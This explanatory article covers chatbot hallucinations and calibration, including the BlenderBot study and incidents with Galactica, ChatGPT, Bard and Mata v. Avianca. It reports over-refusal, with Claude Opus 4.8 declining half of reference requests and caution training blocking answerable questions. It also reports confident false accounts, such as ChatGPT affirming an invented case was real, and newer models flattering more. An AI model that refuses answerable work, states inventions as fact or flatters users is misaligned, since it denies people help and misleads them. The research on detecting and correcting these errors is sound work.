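# Confident factual errors in chatbots, calibrated uncertainty, and checking answers under hypothetical assumptions

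## How a chatbot forms an answer and what calibration means

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to write replies. Early chatbots stated falsehoods as fluently and confidently as truths, so a reader who did not already know the answer could not tell from the text which was which. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations, and since about 2020 they have tried two main kinds of remedy. One attaches a probability to each answer and tries to make that probability match how often such answers are right, which is called calibration. The other has the model judge an answer again under an assumption, for example that the answer is false, and checks whether its verdict stays the same.

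### From next-word prediction to a reply

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get a probability of 0.95, with the other tokens sharing the rest. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the reply ends. It can take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). Because sampling is random, the same question can get different answers.

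The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the model goes through a huge body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The pretrained model continues text plausibly, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn it into a chatbot. An important part of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers with a high predicted preference. People don't always prefer the true answer, and this training can damage calibration, as it did in GPT-4.

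Nothing in the procedure marks a statement as fact or invention. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew. Three tries gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The model produced each wrong date with the same next-token calculation that gives a famous person's birthday correctly. It gets the form of the reply (a day, a month, the requested format) right because that pattern appears very often in the training text, but the date itself follows no pattern. Fluent wording therefore reflects how familiar the form is, and a reader cannot use it to judge whether the content is true.

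### What the word "hallucination" covers

A hallucination, as the term is used here, is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or made up and that the model presents as fact. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) also counts replies that contradict a document the user supplied or ignore the user's instructions. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. It proposes requiring confidence rather than plausibility, since current models are so fluent that nearly every output would count as plausible. Under that definition, a wrong answer such as "I'm not sure, but maybe June" is not a hallucination, because the reader has a cue to check it. Of 24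 first authors surveyed for the paper, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucinations from other wrong answers, and 4 said that their own work had done so. Published hallucination rates often combine the two, so rates from different papers should be compared with care.

Some people prefer "confabulation", a clinical word for false accounts that fill a gap in memory without any intent to deceive. The US standards agency NIST lists confabulation among the risks of generative AI in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which also notes an objection from commenters that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly, for errors that persist through every rewording of the question. They call an error a "semantic illusion" if some rewording brings out the right answer. When they re-tested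 14 published methods, the ones meant to correct errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. This suggests that remedies that consist of asking again can recover knowledge the model already holds, but help little where the knowledge is missing.

### Four places to read confidence

The wording may carry no information about truth, but other signals do carry some. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) sorts the methods that need no extra training into four families, which correspond to four places to look:

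- Token probability, the probability that the model gave to the words of its answer as it wrote them.
- P(True), the probability of the token "True" when a researcher shows the model a proposed answer and asks whether it is correct.
- Stated confidence, which the model writes out in its reply as a number ("80%") or in words ("fairly sure").
- Agreement among repeated answers: the researcher samples the same question many times and counts how often the answers coincide.

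P(True) and stated confidence look similar but are measured differently. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model receives the question again along with its own full response. For stated confidence, it then writes a number from 0 to 100. For P(True), it chooses between "True" and "False", and the experimenters record the probability it gave to "True", whichever it chose. Stated confidence works with any chatbot, but P(True) needs token probabilities, which are often unavailable for commercial models. With full access to a model's internals, researchers can also estimate confidence from a fifth place, the activations inside the network, which Kang and colleagues treat as a separate family.

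Token probability is the oldest and cheapest of these signals, and it has an awkward defect. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the ones before:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low scores. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Averaging over the length of the answer largely corrects this, but a more basic problem remains. The probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1, and the same claim can be worded in many ways. For example, if a model always names Berlin as the capital of Germany, it might write "Berlin" with probability 0.5, "It's Berlin" with 0.3 and "The capital is Berlin" with 0.2. Each reply then has a probability of at most 0.5, even though the model gives no probability to a wrong city.

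Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, call this uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, as opposed to uncertainty over the claim itself. Adding up the probabilities of the paraphrases sometimes works for short answers, but a complex claim has far too many paraphrases, and there is no exact boundary to what counts as one. Questions with several right answers raise the same problem. One of their test questions asks for any prime number below 208, and the model's probability is split among the 46 correct answers. P(True) and stated confidence avoid the problem because the model assesses the claim as a whole. Agreement between repeated answers avoids it if the researcher first groups the answers by meaning.

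### Calibration, and how to measure it

Whatever the source, the result is a number p between 0 and 1 for each answer. The usual definition of perfect calibration comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*:

Pr(the answer is right | p = r) = r, for every r from 0 to 1.

If a system is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Guo and colleagues studied calibration in programs that classify images and documents, well before chatbots. A 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than a five-layer design from 1998, but its confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. They suggest this happens because a network that already gets nearly all its training examples right can still improve its training score by becoming more confident.

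No finite test can check the definition at every value of r, so researchers group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare average confidence with accuracy in each. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Take a model that gives 100 answers, half of them at 90% confidence and half at 60%:

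| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.10, all of it from overconfidence in the upper group. The figure depends somewhat on where the bins fall, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel out.

Suppose a model gives the same 100 answers but attaches 65% confidence to each. All the answers fall in one bin, and 65 of them are right, so there is no gap and the ECE is zero. The model is perfectly calibrated on this set, but its confidence scores are useless for finding the 35 wrong answers. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives a similar example, in which the temperature in Seattle on 4 July is predicted from the historical record for that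 date. Such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack "sharpness", which means how concentrated a forecast is.

The 65% model lacks discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUROC is 1 for a score that separates them perfectly and 0.5 for a score with no discrimination, such as the constant model's. The model in the table gets about 0.55, barely better than 0.5, because accuracy in its two groups differs by only ten points.

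Calibration is much easier to repair than discrimination. Relabelling every "90%" in the table as "70%" reduces the ECE to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.55, because the order of the answers has not changed. This repair requires only a separate set of answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. Guo and colleagues found that adjusting a single parameter was often enough for their classifiers. Improving discrimination requires a signal more closely related to whether each answer is correct, which relabelling cannot provide if it keeps the answers in the same order.

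Researchers have not settled which of the four sources discriminates best, and there may be no general answer. Kang and colleagues tested a range of methods on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. On 1,000 trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.84 and P(True) had 0.77. On school mathematics problems the order reversed, with 0.65 for stated confidence and 0.83 for P(True). Results on calibration conflict too. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) contrasts two earlier findings. In 2023 Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, while in 2024 Ni and colleagues found token probability better on less common questions. The paper also reports that the ranking can change with the measure used, even when the answers are the same. A claim that one source beats another is probably best read as applying to a particular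 model, set of questions and measure.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A model can get a perfect ECE by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence, so researchers often report the Brier score as well. This is the mean of (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.245, and the constant 65% model scores 0.2275. Relabelling the first model's 90% answers as 70% lowers its score to 0.225, slightly better than the constant model's. Because the Brier score penalizes both overconfidence and weak discrimination, it can rank an uninformative model above an informative but overconfident one.

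It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability that she actually believes. If an answer has a chance q of being right and the report is p, the expected Brier score works out as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero only when p = q, so any other report has a higher expected penalty, which makes the rule strictly proper. The forecaster can't control the second term, and because of it even a perfectly calibrated model rarely scores zero. Some reasonable-looking scores are not strictly proper. Under the plain distance |p − outcome|, an answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.42 if the report is 70% and 0.30 if the report is 100%. Training a model on that score would teach it to exaggerate.

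### When to abstain, and what kind of doubt it is

A confidence score is useful mainly because someone can act on it. The simplest action is abstention, where the model replies "I don't know" when its confidence is below some threshold. If the model in the table abstains on its 60% group, it avoids 20 wrong answers and gives up 30 right ones, and accuracy on the rest goes from 65% to 70%. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good, which may well be true for drug doses and probably isn't for trivia questions. Abstention can't improve the accuracy of the constant 65% model, because any threshold keeps all of its answers or none. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, describe systems that take milder actions, such as asking the user for clarification or passing a hard question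 to a larger model. Most tests, though, give one point for a right answer and zero for everything else. Kalai and colleagues point out that under this scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know".

A low probability can also have more than one cause. For a fair coin toss, 50% is the best possible forecast, and studying the coin further will not improve it. This uncertainty comes from chance and is called aleatoric. It remains however much the model learns. Kalai's birthday, however, has a settled answer, and three different dates in three tries suggest that the model lacks it. Uncertainty from lack of knowledge is called epistemic, and better data or a better model can reduce it. Language adds a complication because many requests have many good responses. Different replies to "Tell me a joke" do not show that a model lacks knowledge, so a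 method that treats variety as a warning sign would be wrong in this case.

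## How often BlenderBot was confident and wrong

When someone asked the chatbot BlenderBot whether a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of stone is heavier, it replied, "Feathers, because they are heavier than a kilogram of any other material." Facebook AI Research had released BlenderBot in April 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT. *Linguistic calibration through metacognition*, by Mielke, Szlam and colleagues at Facebook AI Research and Johns Hopkins University, opens with this reply and then measures how common such replies were. The paper's first version dates from December 2020, and a journal published a revised version in 2022 as *Reducing Conversational Agents' Overconfidence Through Linguistic Calibration*.

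The study examines confidence expressed in words rather than numbers. Phrases such as "Obviously, it's…" and "I'm not sure, but…" suggest different levels of trust in the answer that follows, and the team wanted to know whether these cues were reliable.

### Thirteen labels for a reply

The main test used a version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The questions came from TriviaQA, a public collection of quiz questions with lists of accepted answers. The bot received only the question, without documents or a search engine, so it had to answer from what it had retained from training.

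Three crowdworkers then labelled each reply for confidence and correctness. For confidence, they marked whether the reply admitted not knowing, answered with some doubt, or answered confidently. For correctness, they marked whether it was absurd or gave no answer, was wrong but not absurd, was right with a false addition, or was right with nothing false added. A separate label covered replies that ignored the question. For the main results, the team merged the four levels of correctness into right and wrong, counting a right answer with a false addition as right. For example, the bot got credit for naming Hinduism as the religion of Vishnu and Shiva, although it also named Buddhism and Jainism.

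In a sample of 2,000 replies, all three labellers agreed on whether a reply was right 94% of the time, but on how confident it sounded only 44% of the time. One question asked for the tool used to sharpen a knife, and the accepted answer was "steel". BlenderBot answered "a whetstone" without hedging, yet all three labellers marked the reply as doubtful, and two marked it wrong. The final figures use only replies on which at least two labellers agreed, which left 3,793 questions after the team set aside 1,000 for tuning.

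By these labels, 4.8% of the replies were right. An automatic check for whether the reply contained an accepted answer gave nearly the same figure, 4.96%. A text classifier counted 29.45% of the replies as confident (the human labels give 27.8%), and 14% of the confident replies were right. About 24% of all replies in the test were therefore confident and wrong. The 14% includes replies that gave a right answer but added something false. Without those, 8.5% of the confident replies were right.

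### The 20-token minimum

A bot that gets one quiz question in twenty right should mostly reply that it doesn't know. BlenderBot could not say this plainly because of a setting its developers had chosen for other reasons. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) describes how they chose it. They pretrained the model on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, trained it further on conversations written by crowdworkers, and compared versions by showing people pairs of conversations and asking which speaker they would rather talk to for a long time.

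The length of the replies strongly affected these judgements. A program that searches for the most probable reply tends to find short, bland ones, and in the extreme case it answers "I don't know" to almost everything. To prevent this, the developers blocked the token that ends a reply until the reply was 20 tokens long. The average length rose from 9.5 tokens to 21.3, and people preferred the longer replies by 83% to 17%.

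Under this rule the bot could not stop at "I don't know", which takes only a few tokens. Asked how many von Trapp children there were in *The Sound of Music*, it began with "I'm not sure" and then stated that the film was based on a novel by James Fenimore Cooper. Roller and colleagues write that it was "relatively easy to goad" their models into making factual errors. Few errors came up in the test conversations, which started with "Hi!" and rarely got past small talk. A variant that looked things up in Wikipedia before replying was less popular than the standard one, and accuracy had little effect on the choice of configuration.

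The minimum length does not explain the overconfidence, though. Mielke and colleagues ran the same model without the minimum and without a second rule that blocked repeated phrases. Confident replies rose from 29% to 75%, and admissions of not knowing fell from 17% to 8%. The text added to reach the minimum seems to have been largely hedging. Training on conversations is a more likely cause of the overconfidence. With both rules off, the model trained only on Reddit admitted not knowing in 43% of its replies and was confident in 40%. However, a larger Reddit-only model admitted not knowing in only 8%, so this pattern may hold for only one model size.

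### Predicting errors, then rewriting the reply

The proposed remedy changes BlenderBot's tone without changing its knowledge. It starts with a calibrator, a small neural network that uses BlenderBot's internal activations for the question and reply to estimate the probability that the reply is right. The team trained it on 50,000 TriviaQA questions and BlenderBot's replies to them. A program had marked each reply right or wrong by checking whether it contained an accepted answer. The calibrator never saw the accepted answers.

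The team next used control tokens to train the bot to change its tone on command. These are markers that developers add to a model's input and that training links to some property of the output. In the first round, the team left out BlenderBot's wrong replies and trained the model to reproduce the rest, given each question and a marker for how confident the original reply was. Afterwards the marker set the tone, but it often changed the answer too. With the marker for confidence, the model correctly answered only 57% of the questions that BlenderBot had originally got right.

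A second round of training dealt with this by adding the original reply to the input, along with another marker for whether the new reply should keep the original answer. The examples for "same" were pairs of replies that were both right, and the examples for "different" were pairs in which only one was right. This raised the share of right answers that survived a confident rewrite to 88%. People judged 96% of the replies with the confident marker to be confident, but only about 1% of those with a doubtful marker.

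To connect the two parts, the team used the 1,000 questions set aside to search for the cut-off probabilities that made confident replies right as often as possible. Under the resulting rule, the bot rewrites its reply confidently if the calibrator gives at least 0.375 and hedges otherwise, so the rule never calls for "I don't know". This cut-off is low for confident language, but BlenderBot was so weak that the calibrator put only 28 of the test replies above 50%. One of these, at 73%, wrongly named Anakin Skywalker as Darth Vader's son; Anakin is Darth Vader.

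### The results after recalibration

| Tone of the reply | Share of replies before | Right before | Share of replies after | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits not knowing | 31.6% | 0.33% | 12.1% | 1.97% |
| Answers with doubt | 38.1% | 2.29% | 85.9% | 4.79% |
| Answers confidently | 27.8% | 13.75% | 1.8% | 38.89% |

The remaining replies ignored the question. Confident replies were right almost three times as often as before, and confident errors fell from about 24% of all replies to about 1%. Much of that fall came from the bot sounding confident less often, and a bot that hedged every reply would have made no confident errors. The calibrator's ability to pick out a small group of replies that were right 39% of the time, compared with 5% for the bot overall, is better evidence that it worked. Most replies in that group were still wrong, so the bot sounded far more confident than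 its accuracy justified.

Recalibration changed the answers slightly but didn't make them significantly more accurate. Overall accuracy went from 4.8% to 5.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In some cases the rewrite replaced one error with another. BlenderBot had originally described the frogmouth, a bird, as a freshwater amphisbaenian (a legless reptile). After recalibration it wrote, "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of freshwater fish." Rewriting an answer to sound more confident could make it worse. With the confidence marker, BlenderBot wrote that there were eight von Trapp children (the film has seven) and listed Johnny Depp among them.

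The table also shows a drawback missing from the headline figures, which is that recalibration made the bot's tone less useful overall for separating right answers from wrong ones. Before recalibration, the bot gave 80% of its right answers and 26% of its wrong ones confidently. If the only signal is whether an answer is confident, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77. Afterwards the shares fell to 14% and 1%, and the AUROC to about 0.56. Confident answers were more likely to be right than before, but most right answers now carried the same hedge as the wrong ones. This is probably because the rule reduced the calibrator's whole range of probabilities to two tones, with a high threshold for the confident one. More grades of hedging would have kept more of the information.

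### What the calibrator detected

Mielke and colleagues conclude that BlenderBot's internal states are good predictors of whether its answer is right, but that its wording did not reflect this information. The table suggests that the wording did reflect some of it, and that the main fault was that BlenderBot's tone was far too confident across the board. Confident replies were correct about 40 times as often as replies that admitted not knowing.

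The calibrator's ECE was 0.018, but a constant forecast of 5% would have scored about as well. The paper also reports the average negative log-likelihood, which is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score, with lower being better. The calibrator scored 0.165 and the constant forecast would score about 0.20, so the calibrator's predictions did contain some information about individual replies, but not a great deal.

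It is also unclear where the information came from. A calibrator trained on the question alone, without the reply, predicted correctness as reliably as the full version. BERT, a separate language model with no access to BlenderBot's activations, did reasonably well from the words. Some phrasings helped with the prediction, since BlenderBot tended to do well on questions containing "city is" and badly on questions beginning with "Who". Much of what the calibrator learned may therefore be which kinds of question BlenderBot usually got right, and an outside observer with 50,000 marked examples can learn that too. The signal is still just as useful for choosing a tone, but these results weaken the reading that the bot in some sense knew when it was wrong. Anthropic later tested that idea with much larger models.

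The experiment used only trivia questions and tested one small model, which failed nearly all of them. The calibrator was trained and tested on questions from the same collection, so the results don't show how it would do on, say, medical questions. It was also a separate program that would need retraining for each new bot. The paper suggests building the calibration into the model instead, and Lin and colleagues moved in that direction in 2022 when they trained GPT-3 to state its own confidence.

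### Hedging words in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers still pursue the original goal of matching hedging words to the probability of being right. The method in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is broadly similar to the BlenderBot remedy but has many more grades of doubt. It corrects a confidence score using answers that someone has already marked, looks up phrases that readers would take to mean the corrected score, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. On five open models, this cut the calibration error of the wording by up to 58% when the marked answers came from the same test, and it did clearly better than telling the model to hedge. The team used three small language models in place of human readers and checked them against human ratings. The method takes a lot of computation, because the most effective confidence score required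 20 sampled answers per question.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that hedges should instead match the model's own uncertainty, meaning how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. They say confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough for a stricter standard. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by declining to answer also meant losing 52% of the right answers. Their standard is easier to meet but weaker, since BlenderBot's confident tone would have met it if the bot had given the feathers answer every time.

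Current models do not reliably meet even this standard. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls how much doubt it expresses. In the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, expressed doubt correlated with disagreement among repeated answers at 0.59 on TriviaQA, but at only 0.05 on another set of trivia questions. Adjusting the activations along that direction so that expressed doubt matched the disagreement cut confident errors by about 30% on average across three models, but refusals became more common.

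Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, allowed for the possibility that models use hedges consistently but with different meanings from ours. For each of 13 models, they estimated the confidence associated with each phrase on one task, then used that estimate to predict the model's confidence in other answers containing the phrase. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions for GPT-5 were off by an average of 0.11 within the same task and 0.26 on a different task. A user who had worked out how much confidence GPT-5's "probably" indicated on one kind of question could not safely assume it indicated the same on another.

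## Confident errors from Galactica, ChatGPT and Bard

BlenderBot's errors mostly interested researchers. Between November 2022 and February 2023, Meta, OpenAI and Google each presented a far more capable language model to the public, and people outside the field began finding confident errors in answers they meant to use.

### Galactica

Meta opened an online demonstration of Galactica, a language model for science, on 15 November 2022. Its developers had trained it on about 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific texts, and offered it as a tool for summarizing research and writing encyclopedia articles. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried it on subjects he knew. When he asked about reconstructing clothed people in 3D from a single image or video, Galactica cited a nonexistent paper and a nonexistent code repository, and credited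 both to a real researcher. Black wrote on Twitter that every answer he got was wrong or biased "but sounded right and authoritative". Other users got an encyclopedia-style history of bears in space. Meta took the demonstration offline on 17 November, though researchers could still download the model.

Galactica's developers marked the references in its training text so that the model would learn to predict which paper a passage should cite. This works best for famous papers, which appear in the text many times. For a narrow topic, the model can combine a likely author with a likely title and may cite a paper that does not exist, even though the developers selected the training text carefully.

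The demonstration site warned that language models are often confident but wrong. However, the warning applied equally to every answer, so it didn't help users find the false ones. Confidence scores with the same flaw are said to lack discrimination.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free public demonstration on 30 November 2022, and it had a million users within five days. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, described how people in the field tested its limits and posted the results. Some of the failures involved ordinary facts. When Mike Pearl of Mashable asked for the largest country in Central America that isn't Mexico, ChatGPT answered Guatemala. The right answer is Nicaragua, and Honduras is also larger than Guatemala. Any atlas lists these areas, so the error probably wasn't due to a gap in the training text.

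On 5 December Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT. Its moderators explained that too many of these answers were wrong, though they typically looked as if they might be good, and that they were very easy to produce. The site relied on volunteers to check answers, and checking each one took no less work than before.

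OpenAI warned in its launch post that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". It also noted that the model might respond that it didn't know the answer to a question, then answer correctly after a slight rewording. So in some cases ChatGPT failed to retrieve something it had learned. Kim and colleagues later called such failures semantic illusions.

### Bard

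Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. A promotional animation showed someone asking which new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. Bard listed three, and the last was that the telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. But astronomers using the Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004, 17 years before the Webb telescope was launched.

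Reuters reported the error on 8 February, the day Google presented its AI plans at an event in Paris. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by almost 8% that day, cutting its market value by about $100 billion. Investors were probably also reacting to the event itself and to Microsoft, which had shown a chatbot in its Bing search engine the day before. Google said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, and began a programme with outside testers that week.

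Bard's false claim may have started from a true one. In September 2022 NASA announced that the Webb telescope had taken its first image of a planet outside the solar system, and changing "its first" to "the first" makes that statement false. Google's own publicity contained the error. Such an error is harder to notice than an invented paper because most of the surrounding facts are right and a quick search brings up pages that seem to confirm it.

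### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He assumed in his prompts that such decisions existed, and ChatGPT supplied some.

The resulting court filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations and internal citations, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions maintained by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. One was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case, and it replied that it was and that he could find it in the standard legal databases. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the citations,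 Mata's lawyers defended them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. They also had to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because of how they behaved after others raised the problem.

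Mata is the best-known case of its kind, but Charlotin's database includes an earlier one. On 8 May 2023, an appeal court in Western Australia found that authorities cited by a man representing himself did not exist, and suggested that he might have had help from a program such as ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's three reasons

The launch post gave three reasons why false answers were hard to fix. All of them concern post-training.

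The first was that reinforcement learning had no source of truth. RLHF rewarded ChatGPT for replies like those that OpenAI's trainers had ranked highly, whether or not the trainers had checked the facts. Suppose two replies give different dates for a treaty, and the one with the wrong date is better written. A trainer who doesn't look up the date will probably prefer that reply, and ChatGPT will become slightly more likely to write replies like it. Developers later avoided this problem in much of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, but most questions of fact have no such check.

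The second reason was that training the model to be more cautious makes it refuse questions it could answer correctly. A recent test suggests how large this effect can be. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked models to supply it without a web search. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time and invented a reference 10.2% of the time, the lowest invention rate of any model. At most 37.7% of its responses therefore named a real paper. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 rarely declined. At least 77.6% of its responses named a real paper, and at most 22.4% were inventions. The comparison is rough because coverage of the passages varied between models, but the drop in real references seems to have been much larger than the drop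 in invented ones. Opus 4.8 was also not very selective about when to decline, since 21.3% of the references it did supply were invented.

The third reason is that the model learns to imitate example answers that people write. OpenAI explained that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but the examples reflect what the human knows. This can teach a model to make things up.

Suppose trainers write answers to 200 questions whose answers are dates. The pretrained model has retained 120 of the dates and nothing usable about the other 80, but the trainers can't tell which ones it has retained. They look up all 200 and write the correct dates. For a question about when a village bridge opened, the trainer writes "14 May 1887".

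Training then raises the probability of the words in these answers. For the 120 familiar dates, this encourages the model to state what it has already learned. For the bridge, suppose the model can narrow the date down only to the 1880s. The best it can do is spread its probability over about 3,650 days, so 14 May 1887 gets roughly 0.03%. Repeated training might make it memorize that date, but this wouldn't help with any other bridge. However, all 200 answers respond to a question about a date with a date and never with "I don't know", and the model does carry this pattern over to new questions. When a user asks about a second bridge, the model picks one of the thousands of plausible days and states it exactly as it would state a date it had learned.

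A trainer who could see what the model had retained would have written "I don't know" for the 80. The model could then have learned to give a date when it has one and to abstain otherwise. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the same account in a talk covered by The Decoder, an AI news site. He added that, conversely, training on incorrect answers can lead a model to withhold things it knows. He predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because those answers contain facts the small models never learned.

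OpenAI's reasons better explain why the errors survived post-training than where they came from. Galactica, which was not trained on human preferences, also invented papers. Kalai and colleagues later traced the errors to the statistics of pretraining, and argued that they persist because tests reward guessing.

### Why people believed the answers

A person who cites a case by name, volume number and page has usually looked it up, so such detail is reasonable evidence of knowledge in people. A language model can produce the same detail just as easily without the knowledge. Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) reported that ChatGPT had no yardstick for assessing accuracy, but the form of its answers would not have reminded readers of this.

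Experience with search engines also misled people. The pages a search engine returns may contain errors, but they exist. Schwartz told the court that he had thought of ChatGPT as a kind of search engine and hadn't considered that it could make up cases, so asking it whether Varghese was real seemed like a sensible check. A second search might have turned up the court's own record, but ChatGPT's second answer came from the same model as the first, with the invented case already in the conversation.

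Research at two universities suggests that style affects trust even when the content is wrong. In 2026 communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands compared an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information with a curt one that gave correct answers. Users rated the two equally highly, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. They may still have considered accuracy, marking the eloquent system down for its errors and up for its style by similar amounts. Even so, a developer who relied on these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the accurate system. OpenAI described the same weakness in its rankings.

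The other study, by Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State, varied how conversational a chatbot was. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people trusted the more conversational versions more, even when the information was "ridiculously wrong" in the researchers' words. Liao and Sundar say this is because a conversational style weakens people's usual suspicion that machines lack intuition and judgement. Sundar added that a chatbot's reply seems tailored to the user because it addresses their exact question. Tools for verifying the answer made people more sceptical.

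### Public errors in late 2026

Chatbots have improved a great deal since these incidents, and many can now search the web before answering. OpenAI still warns on its help pages that ChatGPT may express high confidence in incorrect answers.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun testing leading chatbots on questions that matter to the public. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff put the same 22 questions to several models every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. The common faults were presenting outdated information as current and describing rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases a model was clearly inconsistent,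 and one stopped giving a coherent answer. The outdated figures and misapplied rules resemble Bard's telescope claim more than Galactica's invented paper, because each is based on a true statement.

Chatbots appear to have more trouble with claims that have only just started to circulate. Full Fact (2026) also asked chatbots about fake content and false stories that were then spreading online. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after the charity published articles on the claims.

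The evidence on invented references is mixed. Across the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested, 55.4% of responses were inventions. The set included small and old models, but the figure was still 35.3% for the five released in 2026. References that led to a real paper often contained false details too. They gave the right journal 97.1% of the time but the right list of authors only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the model had usually got the first author right and made up the rest.

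By contrast, Gubailovsky (2026), in *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more*, reports in the Russian magazine *TechInsider* on a Stanford study which found that the newest language models hardly invent references any more. The researchers repeated the original prompts for 50 widely cited quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The two results may be compatible, because Topaz and colleagues asked for one missing reference in a specialized passage and required an identifier, which is probably harder than the prompts in early papers on the problem. Their newest model also dates from May 2026, earlier than the newest ones in the Stanford study.

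Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 references to work that does not exist. These invented references disproportionately credit scholars who are already prominent, as one would expect if models fill in authors by choosing likely names.

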